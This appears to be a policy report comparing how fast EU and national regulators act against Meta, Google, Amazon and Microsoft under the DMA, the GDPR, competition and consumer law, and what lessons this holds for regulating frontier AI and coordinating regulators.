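The Commission opened market investigations into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure on 18 November 2025. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported preliminary findings against both in June. Kitson's *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA* (2026) describes the work as a joint investigation with the Dutch competition authority.

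On 8 December 2026, nearly 13 months after it began investigating them, the European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* calls them the first cloud gatekeepers. They have six months to comply (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*), so their duties should begin in June 2027, more than three years after the first duties applied to other services.

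*EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to appeal and that Microsoft objects to the Commission leaving out Google's cloud service. In a third investigation, due to end in May 2027, the Commission is examining whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services. It might therefore conclude, just before Amazon and Microsoft have to comply, that the duties need changing.

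The Commission finished the cloud investigations close to its 12-month target, but the process from opening to compliance will take almost 19 months. At their recent pace, AI time horizons would grow more than thirtyfold in that time. Designation that slow may suit a cloud company that has led its market for years, but it would be too slow for deciding which AI models need safety checks.

AI services are not on the DMA's list. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a few weeks after the law entered into force. The Commission instead reaches AI through the services that are on the list:

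- Google's AI-written answers appear in its search results, so the ban on favouring its own services can apply to them. The Commission was still monitoring them in April 2026, about a year after their launch in the EU.
- Android is a designated operating system. One of the 2026 specification proceedings concerns giving rival AI services the same access to phone features as Google's own assistant, Gemini.
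- Google Search must share data with competing search engines. The other specification proceeding will decide whether chatbots that search the web can qualify for that data.
- Article 5(2) limits how gatekeepers combine personal data, and the Commission has discussed with them what this means for training AI models.

This approach let officials start work on AI without waiting for a new law. It works best when a gatekeeper adds AI to an older product. It doesn't cover a separate chatbot from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, neither of which is a gatekeeper.

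The Commission could designate a chatbot as a virtual assistant, a listed type of service that has no designated gatekeepers so far. In April 2026, it was still assessing whether any AI service should qualify. It could also examine whether AI needs its own category. Many respondents to the AI questionnaire wanted firm enforcement of the current rules, many others wanted to extend them, and a smaller group that included gatekeepers thought it was too soon to intervene.

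The three-year thresholds would delay a designation even if the category were clear. Suppose a chatbot passes 45 million monthly users in the EU in January 2027 and stays above that level. It would need to meet the threshold in 2027, 2028 and 2029, so its owner would notify the Commission in early 2030. The Commission would then need time to decide, and the owner would have six months to comply, so the duties would probably begin in the second half of 2030.

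A market investigation could shorten this. The Commission can also impose lighter duties on a company that is likely to become a gatekeeper, but it had not used that power by the time of the review.

Other parts of the DMA would transfer to frontier AI more easily. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission before they buy a company in the digital sector, even when the deal is too small for an EU merger review. They had reported 55 planned deals by the end of 2025, and most of that year's acquisitions involved AI. The Commission received 152 reports through its whistleblower tool between May 2024 and the review, and some led to investigations or added to existing ones. A similar duty to report new models, with a safe way for employees to raise concerns, would give an AI authority information before it had to prove that anyone had broken a rule.

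The duties would need a different trigger, because a dangerous model may have very few users. The hacking model in the earlier example had no users outside its developer for six months, so it would have stayed below the DMA's user thresholds.

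## The same conduct under different laws

A case may be slow because it is hard rather than because the law is slow, so comparing laws is fairer when authorities pursue one company for one practice under several of them. The best examples involve Meta. Authorities have challenged its use of personal data for advertising under data protection, consumer and competition law, as well as the DMA. Two of Meta's decisions about AI have also raised questions under more than one law.

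### Personal data for advertising

The GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018. That day noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints that Facebook and Instagram forced people to accept personalised advertising. Meta said it did not need their consent. Its terms promised a personalised service, so it argued that using people's data for advertising was necessary to fulfil its contract with them.

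Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for Meta, took over the complaints. In October 2021 it sent its counterparts in other countries a draft decision that accepted the contract argument and faulted Meta mainly for failing to explain itself clearly. Ten objected, and the dispute went to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together and can overrule one of them. The EDPB rejected the contract argument in December 2022, and on 31 December the Irish authority adopted decisions fining Meta €390 million.

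In April 2023 Meta changed its legal argument but not its practice, switching to "legitimate interests", a ground that lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh people's rights. In July, the CJEU ruled in the German Facebook case that Meta could not rely on that ground for personalised advertising. Norway's authority then ordered a temporary ban, the EDPB told Ireland to extend it across Europe, and in November 2023 Meta began asking for consent.

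The first decision took 4 years and 7 months, and about a quarter of that time came after the Irish draft, while the authorities argued. Theory predicted such a delay wherever one authority needs others to agree. But the argument also changed the result, since Ireland alone would have let Meta rely on contract as its legal ground. The GDPR can work much faster when a single authority decides. On the same day in 2018, noyb filed a similar complaint about Google's Android phones. The French authority could decide that case alone, and it fined Google €50 million eight months later.

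Consumer law was quick too, but it dealt with a narrower issue. In April 2018 the Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case about how Facebook described itself to new users, whom it told that the service was free and always would be. By December the authority had fined the company €10 million, half for hiding the commercial use of people's data at sign-up and half for passing data to other companies by default. Italian courts upheld the first half and struck out the second, in litigation that ended in March 2021. In February 2021 the authority fined Facebook another €7 million because the company still had not complied.

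None of this bound consumer authorities elsewhere. In September 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU whether a company misleads consumers by advertising an online service as free while exploiting their data. The Italian authority had answered that question nearly seven years earlier.

### "Consent or pay"

In November 2023, Meta began asking people in the EU to either consent to fully personalised advertising or pay a monthly subscription for Facebook and Instagram without advertising. BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, complained to consumer authorities that month, and its members complained to data protection authorities in February 2024. On 25 March 2024, the Commission opened its own case under the DMA, whose duties had first applied less than three weeks earlier.

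The European Commission decided the case on 23 April 2025, fined Meta €200 million and gave the company 60 days to comply. The Commission's *Digital Markets Act Data related obligations sub-group to the High-Level Group* (2025), the minutes of a meeting between regulators, explains that Meta had offered no equivalent service that used less data, and that users' consent was not valid because of the imbalance of power between them and the company. The fine covered only March to November 2024, because Meta then added a free option with less personalised advertising. The Commission left that version for later, which helped it finish in 13 months, but the decision therefore did not cover what users were seeing when it was published.

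Getting Meta to change those screens took longer. Meta made small adjustments in June 2025. Bloomberg's *Meta Faces New EU Tech Antitrust Clash After €200 Million Fine* (2025) reported that the Commission warned in July that the model needed more work, which raised the prospect of periodic fines. In December Meta agreed to change how it presents the options, starting in January 2026. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) calls this the first time that Meta's social networks have offered such a choice. In its yearly compliance report, Meta (2026) dates the choice to November 2024 and maintains that it went far beyond what the DMA requires.

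The disagreement is partly about how many people saw the earlier option. BEUC's *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) explains that users first chose between paying and seeing advertising, and then saw a screen saying they were "all set". Those who stopped there never saw the less personalised option. Meta has removed that screen, and from March 2026 users could no longer dismiss the choice.

BEUC still considers the new version unlawful. The less personalised option appears only at a later step, and people who choose it get advertising breaks that interrupt their browsing. BEUC accepts that a service may change when a company has less data to work with, but sees no reason why less data should make breaks necessary. Meta would probably answer that less personalised advertising earns less. BEUC is a complainant, so its view is not neutral, but its point about the breaks is hard to dismiss,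 because the law requires an equivalent option and the breaks make the free one deliberately more annoying.

Meta has appealed against the fine. According to MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025), it argues that the Commission misread an earlier EU judgment, ignored the views of data protection authorities and refused it access to information. The appeal was still pending in May 2026. Meta's challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper suggests how long this appeal may take. Meta filed that case in November 2023, and PPC Land's *EU court kills Meta's Marketplace gatekeeper status but keeps Messenger* (2026) reports that the General Court ruled on 3 June 2026. Meta won on Facebook Marketplace, but the Commission had already ended that service's designation more than a year earlier. If the appeal against the fine takes as long, it will end around the beginning of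 2028, and either side could then appeal to the Court of Justice.

The table compares these cases with the German one. Durations run from the date the authority opened its case or, for the GDPR and EU consumer law, from the date the complaint arrived.

| Route | Start | First decision | Changed conduct | Final judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German competition law | March 2016 | 2 years 11 months | 7 years 3 months | None; case closed after 8 years 7 months |
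| Italian consumer law | April 2018 | 8 months | Not by February 2021 | 2 years 11 months |
| GDPR, Ireland | May 2018 | 4 years 7 months | 5 years 5 months | Meta appealed; compliance still under review in May 2025 |
| EU consumer law | November 2023 | None by early 2026 | 1 year, in part | None |
| DMA | March 2024 | 1 year 1 month | 1 year 10 months | None; appeal pending |

Among the cases that reached a decision, the DMA case changed conduct fastest. Italian consumer law produced the fastest decision of all, but it is also the clearest example of a quick decision that achieved little. The "changed conduct" column needs some caution because the routes asked for different things. The Italian authority wanted an honest description of the service, the Irish one a valid legal ground, and the Commission an equivalent service that uses less data. One change can also count for two routes. Meta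 introduced the less personalised option in November 2024 while consumer authorities and the Commission were pressing it, and nobody outside the company can say which of them prompted the change.

### What the DMA case inherited

The length of the DMA case is an unreliable measure of how fast the DMA works, mainly because others had already done much of the legal work under the GDPR. Barczentewicz, in *Discussing the European Commission's Meta ("pay or consent") decision with Eric Seufert*, describes a "long road through two regulatory regimes". By the time the Commission opened its case, Meta had tried to justify personalised advertising by contract and by legitimate interests and had lost on both, which left only consent. The DMA uses the GDPR's definition of consent, and the CJEU had already explained in July 2023 how a company's dominance affects whether people consent freely.

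The new choice screens came 7 years 8 months after noyb's complaint and almost ten years after the German case opened, much longer than the DMA case alone took. Apple's DMA case about offers outside the App Store was equally quick, and it also followed an antitrust decision on similar conduct.

Some of what the Commission inherited was unhelpful. Under the 2023 judgment, people who refuse consent must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta built its subscription on those words, and they are probably its best argument on appeal. The data protection authorities had not settled the matter before the DMA case began either. The EDPB's opinion that large platforms will rarely get valid consent from a choice between paying and accepting came out later, in April 2024. It isn't binding, which is why the General Court refused to hear Meta's challenge to it. MLex's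 *Meta's appeal over 'consent or pay' rejection published by top EU Court* (2025) reports that Meta has appealed that refusal.

Part of the DMA's speed came from the law itself and would carry over to a case with no history behind it. The Commission did not have to prove dominance, which had occupied the Bundeskartellamt for much of its case. It also did not need other authorities to agree, a step that had held up Ireland for more than a year. And because the text of the law includes the duty to offer a less personalised equivalent, the Commission could find a breach without first deriving that duty from general principles.

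A frontier AI law could copy all three, but it would have no case law on central questions such as when a safety test is adequate or when a developer has reduced a risk far enough. Its first contested cases would therefore probably take longer than 13 months, and the GDPR's early record may be a better guide to them than the DMA's.

### Rival AI assistants on WhatsApp

Businesses can connect their software to WhatsApp to talk to customers. OpenAI and other developers used this connection to offer their AI assistants inside the app. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced new terms that banned general-purpose assistants from using the connection. The ban would apply to existing assistants from 15 January 2026 and would leave Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one in the app.

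The Italian competition authority had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for building Meta AI into WhatsApp, so it could widen that case, which it did on 25 November. It gave Meta a week to argue against interim measures. escadas's blog post *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* quotes the authority's reasons for urgency: developers had "unrepeatable" opportunities to train their models at this stage of the market, use of AI assistants was growing exponentially, and only Meta could reach WhatsApp's huge user base. The authority imposed the measures before the end of December, so the ban never took full effect in Italy.

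The Commission opened its own case on 4 December and in February 2026 proposed interim measures for the European Economic Area except Italy, which the Italian order covered. Meta then let rival assistants back in, but for a fee. The Commission judged that the fee had the same effect as a ban, but it had to issue new objections in April before it could act. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The order came six months after the case opened and almost five months after the ban took effect. Meta's change of policy probably accounts for some of that time, which suggests that a company can slow even an emergency procedure by changing its conduct partway through.

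EU law allows interim measures only when there is an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent need to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition. On the first condition, the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) finds that Meta appears to have dominated consumer messaging apps since at least January 2023 and to have abused that position by closing infrastructure it had built for other companies and previously kept open to them.

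That wording matters because a dominant company does not normally have to share its property with rivals unless they cannot compete without it. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the CJEU relaxed that condition for platforms that a company designed for others to use. Meta argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that their assistants strained its systems, and that the fee had restored real access. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected all three arguments.

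The Commission considered the order urgent because small developers still had a chance to challenge large ones and might lose it before an ordinary investigation finished. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta plans to appeal. Meta objects that the order lets OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that do pay. Meta has a point about who benefits, but free access also helps developers far smaller than OpenAI. The Commission can still reach a different conclusion on payment in its final decision, which has no deadline. The order lasts until that decision or June 2029, whichever comes first.

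Six months is very fast compared with the 6 years 7 months it took to reach an order in Google Shopping. The Commission has imposed interim measures only twice under its current competition procedures, which date from 2004. The other order was against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 (PPC Land, *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*). Rogers and Fila, in *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*, attribute this rarity largely to a belief that the legal test is hard to meet. They also think the Commission has fallen behind several national authorities, and the Italian order supports that view.

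In January 2026, the Commission opened a DMA proceeding on rival assistants' access to Android. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that it led to binding measures about a month after the WhatsApp order. Both laws therefore took roughly six months to produce an order about much the same problem. The DMA measures specify a lasting duty, while the WhatsApp order applies only until the Commission decides whether Meta broke the law.

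Emergency powers in an old law can thus work as fast as a new law, at least where the authority only has to reverse a recent change. An order to withdraw a newly released AI model would meet that condition, since customers could usually go back to the previous model. The legal test would be the obstacle, because emergency powers speed up the enforcement of existing duties but don't create new ones, and the developer of the hacking model in the earlier example had not broken any existing rule.

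### Training AI on users' posts

In 2024 Meta planned to train its AI models on what European adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. It paused at the request of the Irish data protection authority, which then asked the EDPB for a common position. In December 2024 the EDPB replied that legitimate interests could justify AI training, depending on the facts. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with the training from 27 May.

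A consumer organisation from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an urgent injunction. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused it on 23 May, four days before training was due to start and less than six weeks after Meta's announcement. On the GDPR, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and no equally effective way to do so with less data. They counted in Meta's favour that the posts were already public, that Meta had removed direct identifiers such as names from the training data, and that people could object or make their posts private.

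noyb argued that because the same legal ground had failed for advertising two years earlier, it should also fail for AI training. Training differs from advertising in that it draws general patterns from millions of people's posts rather than building a profile of one person to influence them. But a person can opt out of an advertising profile later, and it is very hard to remove their posts from a finished model.

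The Cologne court also considered Article 5(2) of the DMA, because Meta planned to put posts from Facebook and Instagram into one training dataset without asking for consent. It found no breach. In its view, a gatekeeper combines personal data only if it links data about the same person from different services, and Meta was not doing that. The court acknowledged that it had no case law to rely on, and that the urgency of the case left no time for the cooperation with the Commission that the DMA provides for.

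The Commission might not have had an answer ready. On 20 May, three days before the ruling, the EDPB asked it at the regulators' meeting whether it would examine Meta's AI training under Article 5(2). According to the minutes, the Commission replied that this could be an interesting topic for a future meeting. A national court therefore interpreted a DMA duty before the law's only public enforcer had taken a position. If the Commission later decides that AI training breaches Article 5(2), national courts will have to follow that decision, but Meta will have finished the training long before then.

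Data protection authorities reached different conclusions from the same facts. The Irish authority, the lead regulator, announced in May 2025 that Meta had improved its notices and objection form, and said it would monitor the training. Hamburg's authority expressed doubts to the Cologne judges and began an emergency procedure that could have banned the use of German users' data for three months. It dropped the procedure after the ruling and called for a common European approach. This came close to a conflict in the strict sense, because one authority was preparing to forbid what another had allowed under the same law.

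The Cologne case also shows that existing law can act in advance, which critics often say it cannot do. The court examined Meta's AI training plan within weeks and could have stopped part of it. But it could consider only whether Meta was entitled to use the data, not how dangerous the resulting model might be.

### Section 19a, a middle course

Section 19a of Germany's competition act came into force on 19 January 2021, a few weeks after the Commission proposed the DMA, and gave the Bundeskartellamt stronger powers over the largest digital companies. *Implementing and Enforcing the EU's Digital Gatekeeper Regulation* (Franck, 2025) calls Section 19a a functional equivalent of the DMA, although it is part of an ordinary competition statute.

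It works in two steps. The Bundeskartellamt first decides that a company is of "paramount significance for competition across markets", a status that lasts five years. It can then ban the company from any of several listed practices, such as favouring its own services or making people agree to have their data combined. The authority does not have to prove that the company dominates a particular market, and the company has to show that its conduct is justified. Appeals go straight to the Federal Court of Justice, bypassing the Düsseldorf court that suspended the Facebook order.

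The authority designated Alphabet in December 2021, less than a year after the section took effect, and had also designated Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft by September 2024. Amazon and Apple appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld each designation in about two years, compared with seven years for the appeals in Google Shopping.

The best comparison with the Facebook case is the Bundeskartellamt's investigation of Google. It began in May 2021 and examined how Google combined data from its services. In October 2023 Google made binding commitments to give users a choice. The case took under two and a half years, with no litigation over the remedy. By then the DMA covered Google's largest services, so the commitments dealt with other services, including Gmail. The timing weakens the comparison a little, because Google knew it would soon have to offer a similar choice under the DMA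 and had less reason to resist.

The authority's overall record is modest. By Franck's count, it had opened seven cases under section 19a by December 2024 and had fully or partly closed three, after the companies made commitments or changed their behaviour. The DMA has also limited what the authority can do, because a national authority applying its own law to a gatekeeper's conduct may only add obligations to those in the DMA.

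Section 19a still shows that legislators can remove specific causes of delay without creating a new regime. The Bundeskartellamt kept its staff, investigative powers and experience with the companies, and designated its first company more than two years before the DMA's duties began to apply. A government that wanted to move quickly on frontier AI could amend an existing law in the same way, by letting an authority designate the leading developers and placing the burden of justification on them.

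Such an amendment would not create a duty that applies without an order. A gatekeeper must obey the DMA without being told to stop first, while a company designated under section 19a may continue its conduct until the Bundeskartellamt orders it to stop. Waiting for an order is tolerable when rivals and users can see the conduct and complain about it, but a developer testing a dangerous model internally might give nobody outside the company a reason to complain.

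## Cooperation between regulators

Coordinating existing laws works only if authorities can share information and agree on who acts. For example, a data protection authority that received a risk assessment for an AI model capable of hacking would need permission to pass it to officials who understand cyberattacks. If the two authorities then disagreed about the danger, someone would have to settle the dispute.

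### From informal contact to a lead authority

The table lists six forms of cooperation, starting with those that bind the authorities least.

| Form | Example | What information may pass | Who settles a disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informal contact | Officials compare notes on a company | Public facts and general views; case files only where a law allows it | Nobody |
| Standing forum | DMA High-Level Group | The same, since membership gives no new right to confidential files | Nobody; each member uses its own powers |
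| Shared staff | National officials lent to the Commission | Files of the case they join, under a duty of secrecy | The authority running the case |
| Joint guidance | Guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR | Drafts and legal views | The authors must agree; courts can differ |
| Duty to consult | The CJEU's procedure from the Facebook case | What the other authority needs to answer, within secrecy rules | Partly unsettled; ultimately the courts |
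| Lead authority | The EDPB in disputes under the GDPR | Whatever the law lets it demand and share | The lead authority, subject to appeal |

The information regulators may share depends more on which authorities are involved than on how they cooperate. The DMA lets the Commission and national competition authorities exchange confidential information about their cases. No equally general rule covers exchanges between competition and data protection authorities. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy* reports that Europe's data protection authorities, meeting in Dublin in July 2026, called for an EU legal basis for sharing information with other regulators. The EDPB wrote to the Commission about this in November and published its *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements* in December. A template saves negotiating time, but two authorities can't use an agreement to share information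 if their statutes forbid it.

A law can require one regulator to share a particular document with another. The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to submit an independently audited description of how they profile consumers, which the Commission shares with the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). According to the Commission, the EDPB has acknowledged that these reports can help to enforce the GDPR. A frontier AI law could likewise require developers to report their safety tests to one regulator, which would share the report with every other authority that needs it.

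Lending staff is a practical way to help a regulator that lacks expertise. In 2025, the Belgian, Italian and Dutch competition authorities assigned staff to the European Commission's investigations under the Digital Markets Act. A government could similarly place its AI model testers in a privacy or export control authority for a single case, without transferring any legal powers.

### The DMA's High-Level Group

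The DMA set up a High-Level Group to keep its enforcement consistent with other laws. Its members come from five bodies or networks:

- the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications
- the EDPB together with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data
- the European Competition Network
- the Consumer Protection Cooperation Network
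- the network of European media regulators

The Commission chairs the group, which can advise it and report on overlaps between the DMA and other rules. The group can't open a case, give a company an order or overrule a member. When the EDPB raised Meta's AI training in one of the group's sub-groups, the group couldn't make the Commission take a position.

In 2025 the group endorsed a joint paper mapping how different laws interact on AI. That December it asked its sub-group on AI to explore closer cooperation on the AI systems that gatekeepers develop and deploy. The European Commission says better coordination should also stop gatekeepers from "exploiting one policy to evade another".

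Such a map helps officials see whom to call when they find a problem outside their field. It is less useful for frontier AI because the group covers only gatekeepers, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not gatekeepers. None of the group's five members specialises in dangers such as hacking or loss of control, although the Commission could bring in its AI Office.

### More than two years of joint guidelines

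The group's discussions led to a larger project. On 10 September 2024, the Commission and the EDPB announced that they would write guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR fit together. They published a draft on 9 October 2025. AZOP's *DMA and GDPR*, a notice from Croatia's data protection authority, calls it the two bodies' first joint guidelines. MLex's *Consultation feedback on DMA, GDPR interplay published by EU Commission, EDPB* (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 4 December and drew more than 100 contributions. In March 2026, the European Commission (2026) expected to adopt the final text in the last quarter of the year. In early December, the EDPB's website still listed the October 2025 draft.

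The draft came 13 months after the announcement, and there was still no final version after almost 27 months. Gatekeepers had to comply with the DMA from March 2024, 19 months before the draft appeared.

The need for two bodies to agree seems to explain only part of the delay. The EDPB alone wrote *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which deal with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. Those guidelines still took just over 12 months from draft to final text, compared with almost 14 months so far for the joint guidelines. The EDPB (2026) also counted only 33 responses to them, so it had less to work through.

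The draft joint guidelines resolve some conflicts between the DMA and the GDPR. For example, the DMA requires Apple and Google to let people install apps and app stores from other companies. A gatekeeper might argue that the GDPR obliges it to control what those apps do with personal data, and then use privacy rules to keep rivals weak. As de Streel and Monti (2026) explain in *DMA Regulatory Interplays*, the draft makes the gatekeeper and the app developer each responsible for their own GDPR compliance, and the gatekeeper should not use contracts or technical measures to dictate how the developer complies. If the gatekeeper restricts an app to protect users, it should record which law requires the restriction and why no other measure would work.

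The word "should" in the draft guidelines leaves companies unsure of their obligations. De Streel and Monti point out that the draft leaves unclear whether a gatekeeper that follows such advice can presume it has complied, or whether one that ignores it risks a penalty. Guidelines don't bind the courts, and the European Commission stressed that these would respect the separate powers of the two bodies.

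The draft came late for AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the draft may help settle issues including the combination of user data for AI training, but by October 2025 the court in Cologne had already ruled on that question, and Meta had been free to start training for more than four months.

Authorities can move much faster when they have a specific question and a deadline, as in the January 2026 specification proceeding on Google's search data. Detailed data would help rivals most, but people's searches can reveal their illnesses, debts or religion. The Commission asked the EDPB for comments on 16 April and received them 19 days later, in a letter from its chair. Talus (2026) warned that the planned anonymisation protected only the person searching, and that the GDPR still covered anyone else whose data was shared. Talus also asked the Commission to monitor the effects, and cautioned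 that the same method might not be enough in other cases. The chair could encourage the Commission to adopt the EDPB's suggestions but not require it to. The Commission issued its decision on 16 July, within the six-month limit.

An authority for frontier AI could use the same arrangement, with a short deadline for specialist advice and one body responsible for the decision. The EDPB was able to answer quickly partly because it had already worked on the subject with the Commission for more than a year. Regulators facing a new kind of AI risk would have less earlier work to rely on.

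### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

Britain has gone further than most countries in trying to regulate AI by coordinating existing regulators. In its March 2023 white paper, the government asked them to oversee the use of AI in their own fields and considered it premature to regulate the underlying models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that the government's 2021 AI strategy had already listed contradictory approaches and overlapping mandates among the drawbacks of relying on existing regulators. In 2022, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, also identified a lack of AI expertise, poor coordination and scarce resources.

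Four regulators had already founded the main forum for coordination, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in 2020: Ofcom (the communications regulator), the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority. They use it to share good practice, avoid duplication and make their rules more consistent. Membership is voluntary, and the forum can't bind its members.

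In April 2024 the DRCF opened its AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot with about £2 million of government funding. A company with a new product could ask a question that concerned at least two of the DRCF's member regulators and receive a single informal answer. This could save a start-up from having to approach each regulator separately. But using the Hub was voluntary, and a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny had no reason to ask. The number of questions answered could indicate demand for advice, but finding out whether the advice made products safer would require following companies afterwards and comparing them with similar ones that received no help.

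Britain put £100 million into technical expertise at its AI Safety Institute, about fifty times the Hub's funding, although the four regulators also have their own budgets. The institute won praise for testing models quickly, but it relied on developers for access.

None of these arrangements gave anyone authority over how developers build frontier models. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired a parliamentary committee on AI, predicted a failure to regulate AI development "where there is no regulator". In February 2024 the government still defended its approach but expected that every country would eventually need binding rules for highly capable models. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and repeated the promise in its first legislative programme. A year later, it had not introduced a bill. *From Turing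 to Tomorrow* suggests that fear of losing investment, particularly from the United States, may have been one reason.

The British experience supports the finding from legal mapping that coordination can't give regulators a power that none of them has. It is weaker evidence about how well coordination handles the risks that existing laws cover, because ministers changed their minds mainly as models improved and warnings about catastrophe grew louder, not because the DRCF had failed at its own task.

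### Korea's agencies and the case for shared supervision

Korean agencies have competed to write the rules for online platforms. In 2021, the Korea Communications Commission and the Fair Trade Commission clashed over a bill to protect platform users. Kang's *Controversy Over Duplicate Regulations 'Onpleob'* reports calls at a forum that October for a formal link between the agencies to prevent overlapping rules. Years later, the legal publisher Chambers still found three authorities taking different approaches. The science ministry favoured self-regulation, the Fair Trade Commission was working on competition rules similar to the EU's Digital Markets Act, and the Communications Commission wanted user protections closer to the Digital Services Act.

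Chambers notes in a separate guide that several Korean bodies have issued AI guidelines for their own fields, including the privacy commission and a telecommunications association under the science ministry. This division of work is a modest form of cooperation if the guidelines agree. Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts the science ministry in charge of preparing the detailed rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Freeman and Rossi would expect a conflict like the platform dispute when agencies share powers and nobody can decide between them. But the agencies disagreed about who should regulate, which doesn't show that companies received incompatible orders.

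Borgogno and Perrazzelli (2025), who work at the Bank of Italy but write in a personal capacity, are more hopeful. In *From principles to practice*, they argue that a comprehensive international agreement on AI is unlikely soon, so supervisors should align their work without waiting for legislators. Their main example is finance. If many banks use the same few language models, they may all sell the same assets at once and turn a fall in prices into a crisis. Each authority would understand only part of this problem, since a financial supervisor would worry about stability, a competition authority about the small number of suppliers, and a data protection authority about customers' records.

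Borgogno and Perrazzelli recommend that authorities share expertise and agree on emergency procedures they can trigger instantly. They also suggest linking regulators' AI systems directly to those of private companies, so that officials can run stress tests and simulate a crisis. They point to forums in Australia, Canada, Ireland and the Netherlands that resemble Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), and to an international network that the DRCF launched in June 2023.

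The article's argument is strongest for harms that spread through industries with experienced regulators. A bank regulator can put indirect pressure on a model's developer by telling banks not to depend on a single model, but it can't make the developer secure that model against theft during training. The article also offers little evidence of what the forums have achieved, since it mostly describes their purpose and when they met.

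### Proposals for stronger coordination

In 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) proposed a Digital Clearinghouse 2.0, a forum where authorities enforcing different digital laws could exchange information and work towards consistent decisions. It would revive an earlier clearinghouse that held its seventh meeting in June 2020. The EDPS also discussed practical obstacles to working together on cases and argued that closer cooperation will need new legislation.

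de Streel and Monti, writing for the think tank CERRE, agree that regulators need to cooperate more but doubt that another network is the best way. The High-Level Group, the European Competition Network and several national forums already exist, and short-staffed authorities can attend only so many meetings. They also object that the EDPS treats data protection as the cornerstone of digital law. In their view, a network should start by accepting that worthwhile aims can clash, then study what its decisions achieve.

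Their own proposals go further. They cite a count of more than 270 EU and national regulators of digital markets, and want a permanent secretariat to support cooperation and a legal way to exchange confidential information. They also propose that when an authority extends a duty to a new service, it should let the company reuse a solution that another regulator has already accepted. In the long term, they suggest a single EU agency that could enforce the DMA, competition law and consumer law together. Amazon, Apple and Google supported CERRE's project, but so did three public regulators and rivals of the gatekeepers such as Mozilla and DuckDuckGo.

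One of their examples also supports the opposite conclusion. They criticise Italy and the Commission for both investigating Meta's ban on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp, and would prefer the Commission to take the lead on conduct that affects the whole EU. But Italy imposed interim measures more than five months before the Commission did. If the Commission alone had been in charge, Italian users might have had to wait as long as everyone else for those measures. *EU cross-regime enforcement, redundancy and interdependence* (de Hert and Hajduk, 2024) argues more generally for keeping several enforcers, provided they depend on one another enough to cooperate. It finds the current EU tools for this cooperation too scattered and calls for a common framework.

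Stronger coordination could also threaten regulators' independence. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to act with complete independence, while the Commission is a political body that also negotiates trade deals. If the Commission could overrule a privacy authority, a foreign government unhappy with a privacy decision could press the Commission to overturn it. Giving this power to an independent agency would avoid some of that pressure, but a government can still influence an agency through its leadership. Britain, for example, replaced the head of its competition authority in January 2025 after judging the authority's plans for economic growth insufficient. A duty to consult carries less risk because each authority still makes its own decisions.

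Confidentiality is harder to resolve. Companies tell a regulator more when they know who will see the information, and a frontier developer's files may describe security weaknesses that a thief could exploit. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. The law also gives authorities powers to demand documents for a stated purpose. If they shared documents freely, one authority could use another's powers to obtain documents it could not lawfully demand itself. A narrow rule like the one for profiling reports answers most of this objection, because it specifies the document, the recipient and the permitted use. It works less well in an emergency, when officials may not know in advance which document matters.

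EU law also protects companies from being punished twice for the same conduct (*ne bis in idem*). In 2022 the CJEU considered the case of bpost, a Belgian postal company that both the postal regulator and the competition authority had fined. It accepted that two authorities may punish the same conduct under laws with different aims. But the rules must make this foreseeable, the authorities must coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalty must be proportionate. Authorities therefore have a reason to cooperate, since a court may overturn the second fine if they don't. De Streel and Monti find it odd that the draft joint guidelines seem to treat consultation as optional.

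### What cooperation has changed

Cooperation between regulators has produced many documents, including a map of AI laws, a draft on the DMA and the GDPR, and a template for future agreements, but there is much less evidence that it changes what companies do. At an event in October 2026, the EDPB (2026) was still asking participants how cooperation between competition and data protection authorities had affected people and businesses, and whether they could give examples.

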